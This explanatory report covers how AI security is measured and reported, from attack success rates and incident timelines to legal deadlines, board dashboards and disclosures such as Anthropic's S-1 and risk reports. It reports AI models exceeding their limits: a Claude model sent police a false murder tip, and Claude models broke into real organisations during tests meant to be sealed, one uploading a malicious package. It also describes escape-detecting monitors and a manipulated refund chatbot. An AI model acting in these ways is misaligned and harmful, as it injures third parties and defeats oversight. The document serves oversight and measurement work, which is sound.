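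Shared tests don't remove every obstacle to comparison. The same judge can err more often on one model than on another. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the goals are well chosen. A model's score also doesn't cover the tools and permissions that a particular company adds, so it can't serve as a score for that company. The refund chatbot needs its own test even if its model ranks first in every column.

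### What to print beside the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring, choose quantities that can be compared, check that the goals represent real violations, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. In the studies they reviewed, they often couldn't tell how researchers had calculated a rate. They warn that testers can seldom fix a faulty comparison later without detailed records, so a company should save the result of every attempt.

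They don't expect all red teaming to produce a rate. A single successful attack can reveal a flaw that nobody had thought of, and the company can fix it without knowing how often it would succeed. When a company does publish a rate, it needs only a few lines to explain it. For the refund chatbot, they might be:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Refund chatbot as customers used it on 3 November 2026, with all its tools and permissions |
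| Attack goals | 50 chosen by the security team, 30 about payments and 20 about customer data |
| Attacker | An outside firm that had two weeks and could adapt to the chatbot's replies |
| Attempts | 10 per goal, each a separate conversation |
| Safeguards | Input filter on, human approval of large refunds off |
| Judge | A language model, with staff checking every reported success and 100 reported failures |
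| Counting rule | A goal counts as achieved if any of the 10 attempts succeeds |
| Result | 6 of 50 goals (12%) and 15 of 500 attempts (3%) |

The company should also state the uncertainty. With only 50 goals, a result of 12 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5 to 24 percent for goals of this kind. If the next test finds 4 successes instead of 6, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the company changes the goals, the number of attempts or the judge, it should also run the new test on the old version of the chatbot so that it can compare the two rates.

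## How are incident response times measured for AI systems?

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works in a test. The damage from a successful attack on a live system also depends on how long the attack continues before someone notices and stops it. Security teams measured these times long before they had AI to protect, but with AI it is harder to say when an incident began and ended.

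### The timeline of an incident

At the invented company, a customer finds a way to make the refund chatbot pay out on other people's orders. The incident then unfolds as follows:

| Event | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The chatbot pays the first false refund | Monday 9 November, 09:00 |
| Detection | An accountant notices the payments | Thursday 12 November, 09:00 |
| Containment | Staff remove the chatbot's permission to pay refunds | Thursday 12 November, 13:00 |
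| Repair | A corrected chatbot goes live and can pay refunds again | Thursday 19 November, 13:00 |
| Notice | The company writes to the customers whose orders the attacker used | Friday 20 November, 13:00 |

Each common metric is the time between two of these events, averaged over all incidents in a period. The abbreviation MTTR is a frequent source of confusion. "MTT" stands for "mean time to", but the R can stand for respond, repair, resolve or recover, and companies don't all define even these words in the same way. Under one common set of definitions, the chatbot incident gives these values:

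| Metric | From | To | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start | Detection | 72 |
| Time to respond | Detection | Containment | 4 |
| Time to repair | Start of repair work, here at containment | Repair | 168 |
| Time to resolve | Detection | Repair | 172 |
| Time to recover | Start | Normal service | 244 |
| Time to notify | Detection | Notice | 196 |

The company could truthfully report an MTTR of 4 hours or 244 hours for the same incident. The attacker could collect refunds for 76 hours, from the start of the incident to its containment. None of the four versions of MTTR measures that whole period, so a reader has to add the time to detect to the time to respond.

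Companies can also define the moment of detection differently. For example, a customer might complain about a strange refund at 09:00 on Tuesday, but nobody reads the message until 09:00 on Thursday. If the company counts detection from when the complaint arrives rather than when someone reads it, its time to detect falls from 72 hours to 24 and its time to respond rises from 4 hours to 52. The total stays the same, so redefining detection improves one figure and worsens the other.

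AI developers publish a timestamped log of each outage, and these logs show that an outage's measured length depends on which event counts as its end. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 3.5* (2025), a fault began at 10:45 on 15 September 2025. The company posted its first notice at 11:07, the model recovered at 11:30, and staff closed the incident at 12:25. The outage lasted 45 minutes if it ended when the model recovered, and 100 minutes if it ended when staff closed the incident.

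A later log, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5* (2026), has no start time for the fault. The first notice came at 13:37 on 22 July 2026, and staff had identified the cause by 14:16, installed a fix by 15:06 and closed the incident at 15:23. One of the two models had recovered by 14:18. Outsiders can calculate several repair times from this log, but not how long the fault went unnoticed.

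### Incidents that set off no alarm

Users notice an outage because they get error messages, but a misbehaving AI system may still pass every check that monitoring software runs. The refund chatbot was allowed to make payments, so the false ones looked like any others until a person compared them with the orders.

Faults in a model's answers can also go unnoticed for weeks. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic about two bugs that made some of its models' answers worse. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and the other lasted from 26 August to 5 September. If an attacker altered a small share of a model's answers, the change would be just as hard to spot as these accidental faults.

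The victims of an AI system's actions may not notice them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests that should have had no internet access. CyberScoop reports that two of the three had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

For some AI incidents, the time to detect depends on which event the company counts as the start. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a model's training data in January, the company might launch the model in March, and someone might first use the hidden trigger in June. If staff find the backdoor in July, the time to detect is about six months from the planting, four months from the launch or one month from the first use. The start of the Sonnet bug could also be dated in more than one way, because its effects grew from 29 August. When the start is uncertain,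 a company can record the earliest and latest plausible dates and report a range.

Investigators also have trouble recreating incidents. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, which describes how Google adapts its security work to AI, Grzelak, Olive and Pande note that some bad behaviour is hard to replicate because a model's answers vary. Without a saved record of the original conversation, including the documents and tools the model used, staff may not be able to tell when the behaviour began or whether it has stopped.

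### What counts as containment?

Google's response teams first contain a threat and then neutralise it, according to Grzelak and colleagues. For a stolen password, containment is simple, since the company cancels the password. For an AI system, staff can choose among several steps that differ in speed and in what they leave open:

| Step | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Inputs or outputs that match the filter | The same attack in other words |
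| Roll back to an earlier version | Flaws that the latest change introduced | Older flaws |
| Remove permissions | The harmful action, however the attacker words the request | A model that is still easy to fool |
| Retrain the model | Attacks like those in the new training data | New kinds of attack |

The first three can take minutes or hours. Retraining may take weeks, and a company that rents its model has to wait for the supplier to do it. The supplier may also have withdrawn the earlier version, which rules out a rollback. Removing permissions is often the surest quick step, but at the invented company it also left honest customers without automatic refunds for a week.

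A company that records containment too early will report a shorter time than it achieved. If staff install a filter at 13:00 and the attacker gets past it with new wording at 15:00, they had not contained the incident at 13:00. Grzelak and colleagues suggest filters that follow fixed rules, because staff can test them separately from the model and get predictable results. One such rule would let the chatbot refund only orders belonging to the logged-in customer. This rule either works or it doesn't, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious language will miss some of it.

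Staff also need to repeat an attack many times to confirm that a repair to the model itself worked. If the attack succeeded 3 percent of the time before the repair, ten failed attempts afterwards are little evidence that it worked, because all ten would fail about 74 percent of the time without the repair (0.97^10). It takes about 100 failed attempts to bring that probability below 5 percent. These attempts test only the original attack, not variations on it.

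Some systems contain an incident before anyone notices it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones) that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is better protection than a fast human response, but blocked attempts belong in a separate count because they can distort the average response time. For example, if a company counts 99 blocked attempts as incidents contained in one second each, and adds one real incident that lasted 100 hours, its average is about one hour.

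### Why averages mislead

Most incidents are short and a few are very long, which makes the mean a poor guide to either. Take ten incidents that lasted 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 720 hours:

mean = (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 9 + 720) ÷ 10 = 750 ÷ 10 = 75 hours

median = the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values = (3 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3 hours

No incident lasted close to the 75-hour mean. If the company halved the length of the nine shorter incidents, the mean would fall only to 73.5 hours. If it changed nothing but had no month-long incident the next year, the mean would drop to about 3 hours, and a board might credit the security team for an improvement that was due to luck.

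The median duration describes a typical incident better than the mean does, but if ten incidents have a median of 3 hours, it would still be 3 hours if the longest had lasted a year. The longest incident probably matters more than the other nine together. A company with only ten incidents can list all ten durations on one line instead of choosing between the mean and the median. With hundreds, it could report the median, the longest duration, and how many incidents exceeded a limit such as 24 hours.

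In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested how well mean incident duration detects real improvement. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running. He repeatedly drew two random groups of incidents from each of three internet companies' outage data, shortened every incident in one group by 10 percent, and compared the means. The shortened group still had the longer mean in 38 percent of the simulations for the first company, 40 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third. Medians and other summary figures did not solve the problem, because incident durations vary too much for a modest improvement to show reliably.

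The VOID, a larger collection of incident reports, fits this result. Courtney Nash and colleagues maintain this public database of companies' own reports of software failures. Its 2021 report found that durations are heavily skewed, with many short incidents and a long tail of lengthy ones. The 2022 report, which drew on about 10,000 incidents, also found no correlation between duration and severity. The VOID contains only what companies choose to publish, and both it and Davidovič's study cover outages more than attacks. But the statistical problem should be worse for AI security, since a company may have only a handful of AI incidents a year.

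Better detection can also make the average look worse. If a company detects five incidents after two days each, its mean time to detect is two days. If it then searches its old logs and finds a sixth incident that began 200 days earlier, the mean rises to 35 days (210 ÷ 6). It therefore helps to report incidents found by searching old records separately from those that staff caught during normal work.

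### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, though the website contained no description of the killer.

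ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives enough dates to reconstruct most of the timeline. The date of discovery comes from the police, who say Anthropic told them.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
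| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account | 83 |

The time to detect was 72 days and the time to notify was 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, and almost nine-tenths of the delay came before detection. If Anthropic had phoned the police on the day it found the tip, they would still have learned of it ten weeks late. But nine days is a long time to pass on one piece of information to one police department, though Anthropic was also investigating other cases, which may account for some of that time.

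The date of containment is harder to establish. According to Bot Mutiny, by 9 October Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. The time to respond, counted from 28 September, was therefore at most 11 days and may have been much shorter. This step could only prevent further cases, because the model had submitted the tip long before anyone at the company knew about it.

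*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The repair has no end date yet, and when a change only reduces a probability, there is no clear point at which the company can log the problem as repaired.

The case also shows why nothing may have triggered an alarm. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid the model to submit forms. A monitor that looked only for breaches of these instructions could have treated the tip as ordinary activity. The police could not raise the alarm either, because their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

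That spam flag kept the harm small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this case and the others it describes had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins the company had disclosed earlier. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) describes one of those break-ins, in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to the internet. The package was online for about an hour, but 15 systems downloaded and ran it. A ranking by duration would put the false tip far above the package, although the package did more damage.

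### Detection times in other AI cases

Anthropic's other disclosures suggest that 72 days is not unusual. The company found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth break-in among them. It had happened in January, so the time to detect was between six and eight months.

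Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe. This is reassuring about break-ins, but Claude could have missed some in its review.

Anthropic moved faster once it knew where to look. According to CyberScoop, in July it began its review, halted all cybersecurity evaluations, identified the three incidents and notified the organisations within roughly a week. Detection seems to have been slow and containment quick in these cases, though they all come from one company. Anthropic also publishes more about its failures than most companies, so its times may look worse than those of companies that never searched.

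People outside Anthropic cannot calculate its average incident response time because they have only the published examples, not the total number of incidents. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked the company how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, and whether it had told the people affected. In a follow-up letter, he complained that Anthropic's reply of 24 August had not addressed the question.

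### What breach studies and penetration tests add

The larger datasets cover security breaches of all kinds, so they can only suggest what to expect for AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. These organisations took an average of 181 days to identify the breach and another 60 to contain it, or 241 days in total. Only 13 percent of them, about 78, reported a breach of an AI model or application, and the 241-day average is not an estimate for that group.

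Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports a much lower figure in *M-Trends 2025*. The median time from intrusion to detection was 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024. Part of the gap between 181 and 11 days must arise because the first is a mean and the second a median. The cases also differ, since Mandiant's include ransomware attacks, in which the attackers reveal themselves by demanding money. In 57 percent of Mandiant's cases, the organisation first heard of the intrusion from an outsider, sometimes the attacker. A board that compares its own detection time with an "industry average" should first check whether that average is a mean or a median and which cases it covers.

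Both studies concern attackers who break in and usually leave traces that security tools can recognise. AI systems that misuse permissions they already have could take longer to catch, because most respondents to the Netskope survey find out what an agent did only after it has acted.

Penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system to find flaws, provide better data on repair. Cobalt, a company that sells these tests, reported in its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* that customers had fixed 69 percent of all serious findings but only 21 percent of those in applications built on large language models. Cobalt benefits when companies worry about untested AI, but it based these figures on its own test records, not opinions. The low rate is also consistent with the difficulty of repairing language models.

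The average repair time can be badly misleading when a company has fixed few of its findings. If a company has 100 serious findings, fixes the 21 easiest in an average of 20 days and leaves the other 79 open, it can report a mean time to repair of 20 days. The median repair time for all 100 findings can't be calculated yet, because more than half are still open. A company should therefore report the share of findings it has fixed and the age of the oldest open one alongside any repair time. These figures don't measure how long an AI incident lasts, since a flaw can stay open for a year without anyone exploiting it.

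### Legal deadlines

Some laws set a limit on the time to notify. They apply to different companies and different kinds of incident, and each has its own starting point:

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
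| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most powerful models | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Larger organisations in important sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notification |
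| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | 4 business days |

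Not all of these deadlines bind companies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until those dates. New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and the SEC rule since December 2023. NIS2 works through national laws, which some member states were late to pass.

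Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for this duty. Its signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under NIS2, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

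The thresholds are high, especially in the laws written for AI. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The false tip in Philadelphia injured nobody and would almost certainly fall outside that definition. Most AI incidents that a company logs will have no deadline under these AI laws, and the time to notify will depend on contracts and the company's own policy.

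At the invented company, the accountant noticed the false refunds on Thursday 12 November at 09:00. If NIS2 covered the company and the incident were significant, the early warning would be due on Friday at 09:00 and the fuller notification on Sunday at 09:00, because weekend hours count. The SEC's deadline would run from the day the company decided that the incident was material, meaning important enough to influence a reasonable investor. If the company decided on 12 November, the filing would be due on Wednesday 18 November. If it decided on 18 November, the filing would be due on Tuesday 24 November. The SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" but sets no number of days. This filing about a single incident is separate from the yearly description of security that listed companies give investors.

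All six deadlines run from when a company learns or decides something, not from when the incident begins. A company could take 72 days to notice an incident, report it the next morning and meet every deadline. To show that it did, the company needs a record of when the first alert or complaint arrived, when a person understood it, and when someone decided the incident was serious enough to report. The first two can be days apart, as with the unread complaint about the refund chatbot, and a regulator may ask why.

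When a company rents its model, the supplier may be the only one able to see that something has gone wrong. If the supplier takes nine days to pass on what it knows, the customer's legal deadline may not start running until the tenth day, while its users remain exposed. A contract can set a shorter limit, such as 24 hours from the supplier's discovery, and the company can then measure whether the supplier meets it.

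## What do boards and investors see?

Engineers and analysts keep the records behind a company's review rates, test results and response times. Directors get a much shorter summary a few times a year. Investors in US-listed companies get a description of how the company manages cyber risk, which need not include any metrics.

### From the test log to the boardroom

At the invented company, the results of the refund chatbot's test could reach the board in five steps:

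| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | Outside testers | All 500 attempts, with the wording of each successful attack |
| Test summary | Security team | Attackers achieved 6 of 50 goals, 4 of them about payments, with human approval of large refunds switched off |
| Quarterly security report | CISO | Chatbot attack success rate: 12% |
| Committee paper | CISO and chief risk officer | AI security: amber |
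| Report to the full board | Committee chair | The committee discussed cybersecurity, including AI |

Directors have no time to read 500 conversations, so somebody has to summarize them. But the second step of summarizing leaves out the most useful facts, that four kinds of attack got money out and that nobody was approving large refunds during the test.

The CISO compiles figures that directors use to judge their performance. Internal auditors can reduce this conflict of interest by recalculating one or two of the figures each year from the original records.

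Most boards hear about security through an audit or risk committee. Some AI developers have a separate reporting line for AI. At Microsoft, for example, the leaders of the responsible AI programme report to a board committee. Microsoft doesn't publish that committee's papers, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee's members see more than the review counts in the company's public report.

### What colours and scores hide

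Suppose the invented company rates an attack success rate green below 5 percent, amber from 5 to 20 percent and red above that. In a test with 50 goals, two successes give 4 percent and three give 6 percent, so one more success changes the rating from green to amber. Yet the rate could rise from 6 to 20 percent and stay amber. The margin of error around the chatbot's 12 percent covers the whole amber range and part of the red.

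Status colours can also hide a trend. In TechTarget's *10 key cybersecurity metrics and KPIs your board wants tracked*, David Lindner, CISO of the software-security company Contrast Security, describes a worrying case in which the average time to fix a critical flaw rises from 7 days to 14 and then to 30. If a company's status turned amber only above 30 days, its board would see green for all three figures.

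A single score causes a different problem, because an improvement in one part can cancel out a decline in another. Suppose the invented company averages four percentages. It then exempts 20 low-risk systems from review, which raises its review rate from 80 to 91 percent, while a change to the refund chatbot makes it easier to attack:

| Component | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 80 | 91 |
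| Inventory coverage | 67 | 67 |
| Control coverage | 75 | 75 |
| Attack goals that failed | 88 | 80 |
| Score (average) | 77.5 | 78.3 |

The score goes up even though the company has reviewed no more systems than before and attackers now achieve 10 of the 50 goals instead of 6. Different weights would change the result, but a director who sees only the score can't check the weights.

Colours are still a quick way to direct attention. They do less harm if the company prints the current value, the previous value and the limit beside them, for example "20 percent, up from 12, limit 5".

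Even a precise figure may mean little to a director. Steve Cobb, CISO of the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, told TechTarget that there is a "language barrier" between security staff and boards. Bob Maley of Black Kite, another vendor, advises security leaders to connect their metrics to the company's finances and operations. For the refund chatbot, a director would learn more from "customers could take false refunds for 76 hours before we stopped them" than from "mean time to respond: 4 hours".

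### Who answers for AI?

A board also needs to know which executive to question about the figures. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey by IANS and Artico Search, an executive-search firm. It asked 514 CISOs who held primary accountability for AI governance, meaning the company's rules and decisions about AI:

| Company's annual revenue | CISOs surveyed | CISO | Chief information officer | Chief AI officer or head of AI |
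|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | Not given |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Not given |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 22% |

Roughly 80 to 100 of the CISOs, or 15 to 19 percent depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. Larger companies did no better than small ones.

The head of security therefore seldom owns AI governance at a large company, so two executives can end up reporting on AI separately. If the invented company's chief information officer reports on the 160 AI systems in the inventory and the CISO reports on the 240 that the scan found, the board will get two review rates for the same company. One of the two executives has to reconcile them before the meeting. If nobody is accountable, the directors may have to do it themselves.

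Only 73 of the CISOs surveyed came from the largest companies, so the lead of chief AI officers over chief information officers there amounts to about three responses. The survey also records what CISOs believe, and a chief executive might name a different owner. Artico recruits security executives and IANS advises them, so both firms benefit when companies create new security posts.

One such post is head of AI security. Among companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65 percent have assigned the role, but only 18 percent have made it a separate job, and the other 47 percent combine it with another leadership position. Among companies with revenue under $1 billion, 44 percent have assigned it, nearly always to someone who also does other work.

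Boards have changed less. Hinton reports that 21 percent of the largest companies have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, compared with 9 percent of companies below $10 billion. Between 43 and 48 percent have no plans for one. An audit committee can also oversee AI security, so these figures don't show how many boards neglect it.

### Thirty minutes a quarter

CISOs typically get 30 minutes a quarter with their boards to discuss all of cybersecurity, according to CSO Online's *Only 30 minutes per quarter on cyber risk* (2026), which reports on a study by IANS, Artico and The CAP Group. If a CISO kept ten minutes for questions, each of the ten metrics that TechTarget recommends would get two minutes. None of the ten is specific to AI, so adding an AI metric such as inventory coverage would mean dropping one of them or leaving less time for questions.

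The study found that these conversations lack depth on threats, particularly from AI and other emerging technologies, and that directors mostly listen. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that boards reported a clear view of current risks and security projects, but that the updates were "more transactional than strategic". The study's findings suggest that good oversight depends more on the depth of the discussion and clear rules about who may decide what than on how often the CISO reports.

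Suppose a company's directors learn that 80 AI systems are missing from its inventory. Reporting this number more often will not help if nobody knows whether the board, the chief executive or each department head has the authority to switch those systems off.

The survey of 113 CISOs that IANS and Artico published in August 2026 gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 80 percent rated senior leadership's understanding of that risk as fair or good, compared with 48 percent of the pessimists (Security Today, 2026). Informed leaders may well make a CISO's job easier, but optimistic CISOs may also rate everyone more generously, and a rating of "fair" does not indicate much understanding.

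The same CISOs scored their current AI risk on a ten-point scale. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, reports an average of 3.7 among those with mature AI security programmes and 7.8 among those with immature ones. These scores are opinions, and the CISOs were partly grading their own work. A board that receives such a score should ask what evidence would change it, because a company can have a policy and a responsible executive and still not know what its AI systems are doing. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) concludes from this survey that technical controls and visibility lag behind governance.

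### Questions for directors

Official and professional guidance tells boards to ask for numbers but mostly leaves the choice of numbers to them. The British government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), written for directors of medium-sized and large organisations, advises boards to require formal reports at least quarterly, set suitable metrics and agree a tolerance, or acceptable limit, for each. For the refund chatbot, the tolerance could be that attackers achieve no payment goal in a test with all safeguards on. Agreeing the limit before the test makes a bad result harder to explain away.

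In the United States, the National Association of Corporate Directors and the Internet Security Alliance publish the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2023). They advise directors to give cyber risk regular and adequate time on the agenda. They also want management to estimate the company's financial exposure, so that the board can discuss which risks to accept, reduce or pass on to an insurer.

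Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests questions about AI in *AI and cyber security: what you need to know* (2024). Directors can ask who is responsible for AI security, which AI assets are critical and how the company protects them. They can also ask what the worst outcome would be if an AI tool failed, and how the company would respond to a serious incident involving one.

Most of these questions need an explanation as well as a figure. The worst case depends on the chatbot's permissions, which neither the review rate nor the attack success rate includes. But a director who gets only explanations can't easily tell whether anything has improved since last year.

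### What US annual reports must contain

Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2023, companies listed in the US must describe several things in their annual reports:

- their processes, if they have any, for assessing and managing material cyber risks, including risks from suppliers
- whether they use outside assessors or auditors for this work
- whether cyber threats have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to
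- how the board oversees these risks, which committee is responsible and how it receives its information
- which managers handle the risks and what relevant expertise they have

The rule does not require companies to publish any metrics, such as their number of incidents, their response times or the share of their systems they have tested. The SEC originally proposed requiring companies to disclose how often their boards discuss cyber risk, but dropped this after objections to the amount of detail.

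The invented company could write that its audit committee oversees cybersecurity, including the use of AI, and that its CISO briefs the committee every quarter. This would be true whether its current review rate was 80 percent or 20 percent. Such a statement would help an investor spot a company that has no process at all, but not tell a good process from a poor one.

The rule also has no separate heading for AI. It defines a cybersecurity threat in terms of unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems. A stolen password clearly qualifies, but a customer who talks a chatbot into a refund is a harder case, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether to mention it.

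Companies have a legal reason to prefer general descriptions. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had praised its own security in public while internal documents described serious weaknesses. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but kept the claims about specific statements on the company's website, including those on passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. A lawyer could conclude that publishing "80 percent reviewed" carries some legal risk that "a robust review process" avoids, because a precise claim is easier to prove wrong.

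### How many companies mention AI risk

Researchers who study these documents usually count how many companies mention a risk. In *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025), the Conference Board, a US business research group, found that 72 percent of the large companies in that index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common concern was reputation, which 38 percent of companies mentioned, while 20 percent mentioned cybersecurity risks from AI.

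For *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), the accounting firm EY reviewed the filings of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. It reports that 48 percent cited AI among the risks their board oversees, up from 16 percent a year earlier. The share that had assigned AI to a board committee rose from 11 to 40 percent.

These increases are too large to be noise, and they show that AI has become a normal subject in company filings, but they are much weaker evidence of companies' exposure. A company's lawyers may add a paragraph on AI because competitors have one, and that paragraph counts the same whether the company runs a few chatbots or hundreds of agents. An investor comparing two companies' AI security would learn only that both mention the risk.

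### Anthropic's filing for investors

Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. The risk factors section of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) starts on page 26. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) puts the section's length at 90 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's filing.

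The warnings that drew the most attention are stated in words rather than numbers. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports one, that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another, that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither warning includes a probability, which would be hard to defend, but an investor can't tell from such wording whether the risk rose or fell over the past year.

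Commentators disagree on how frank the filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of such listings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling its models as ordinary. He also finds much of the text repetitive. Both readings can be right, since a 90-page section can contain startling sentences but little discussion of them.

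The financial parts are far more exact. According to Mowshowitz, they show that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Accounting rules define such figures and auditors check the annual accounts, but no comparable rules exist for an attack success rate.

The SEC rule that sets out cyber disclosures for annual reports doesn't apply to a filing for a new listing, so Anthropic will first have to describe its cyber risk management and board oversight under that rule in 2027.

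Investors in Anthropic also have unusually little say over the directors who see the internal figures. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other directors. Ordinary shareholders who dislike what the company discloses can complain or sell their shares, but they can't replace the board.

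### The risk report and its one-word ratings

Anthropic also publishes a separate risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE, and contains much more about security than a typical annual report. It still gives its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include claims that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.

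In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Readers of a one-word rating can see that the risk went up a step, but not how close it was to the boundary before or how close it is to the next one now.

Elsewhere the risk report gives more precise figures, as in a case described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological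 requests. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the models themselves or reached customer data.

The 90-minute response time was excellent. But if the route was open for three weeks, the response took up only about 0.3 percent of that time, and Anthropic might not have noticed without the tip. A board paper with only the response time would have made this look like a success. Anthropic published both periods, so readers can judge the case properly.

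### What outside reviewers add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these risk reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February edition's argument that AI automating research and development posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

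Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August edition for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A summary saying only that METR agrees the risk is low would be accurate but would omit most of what an investor needs to know.

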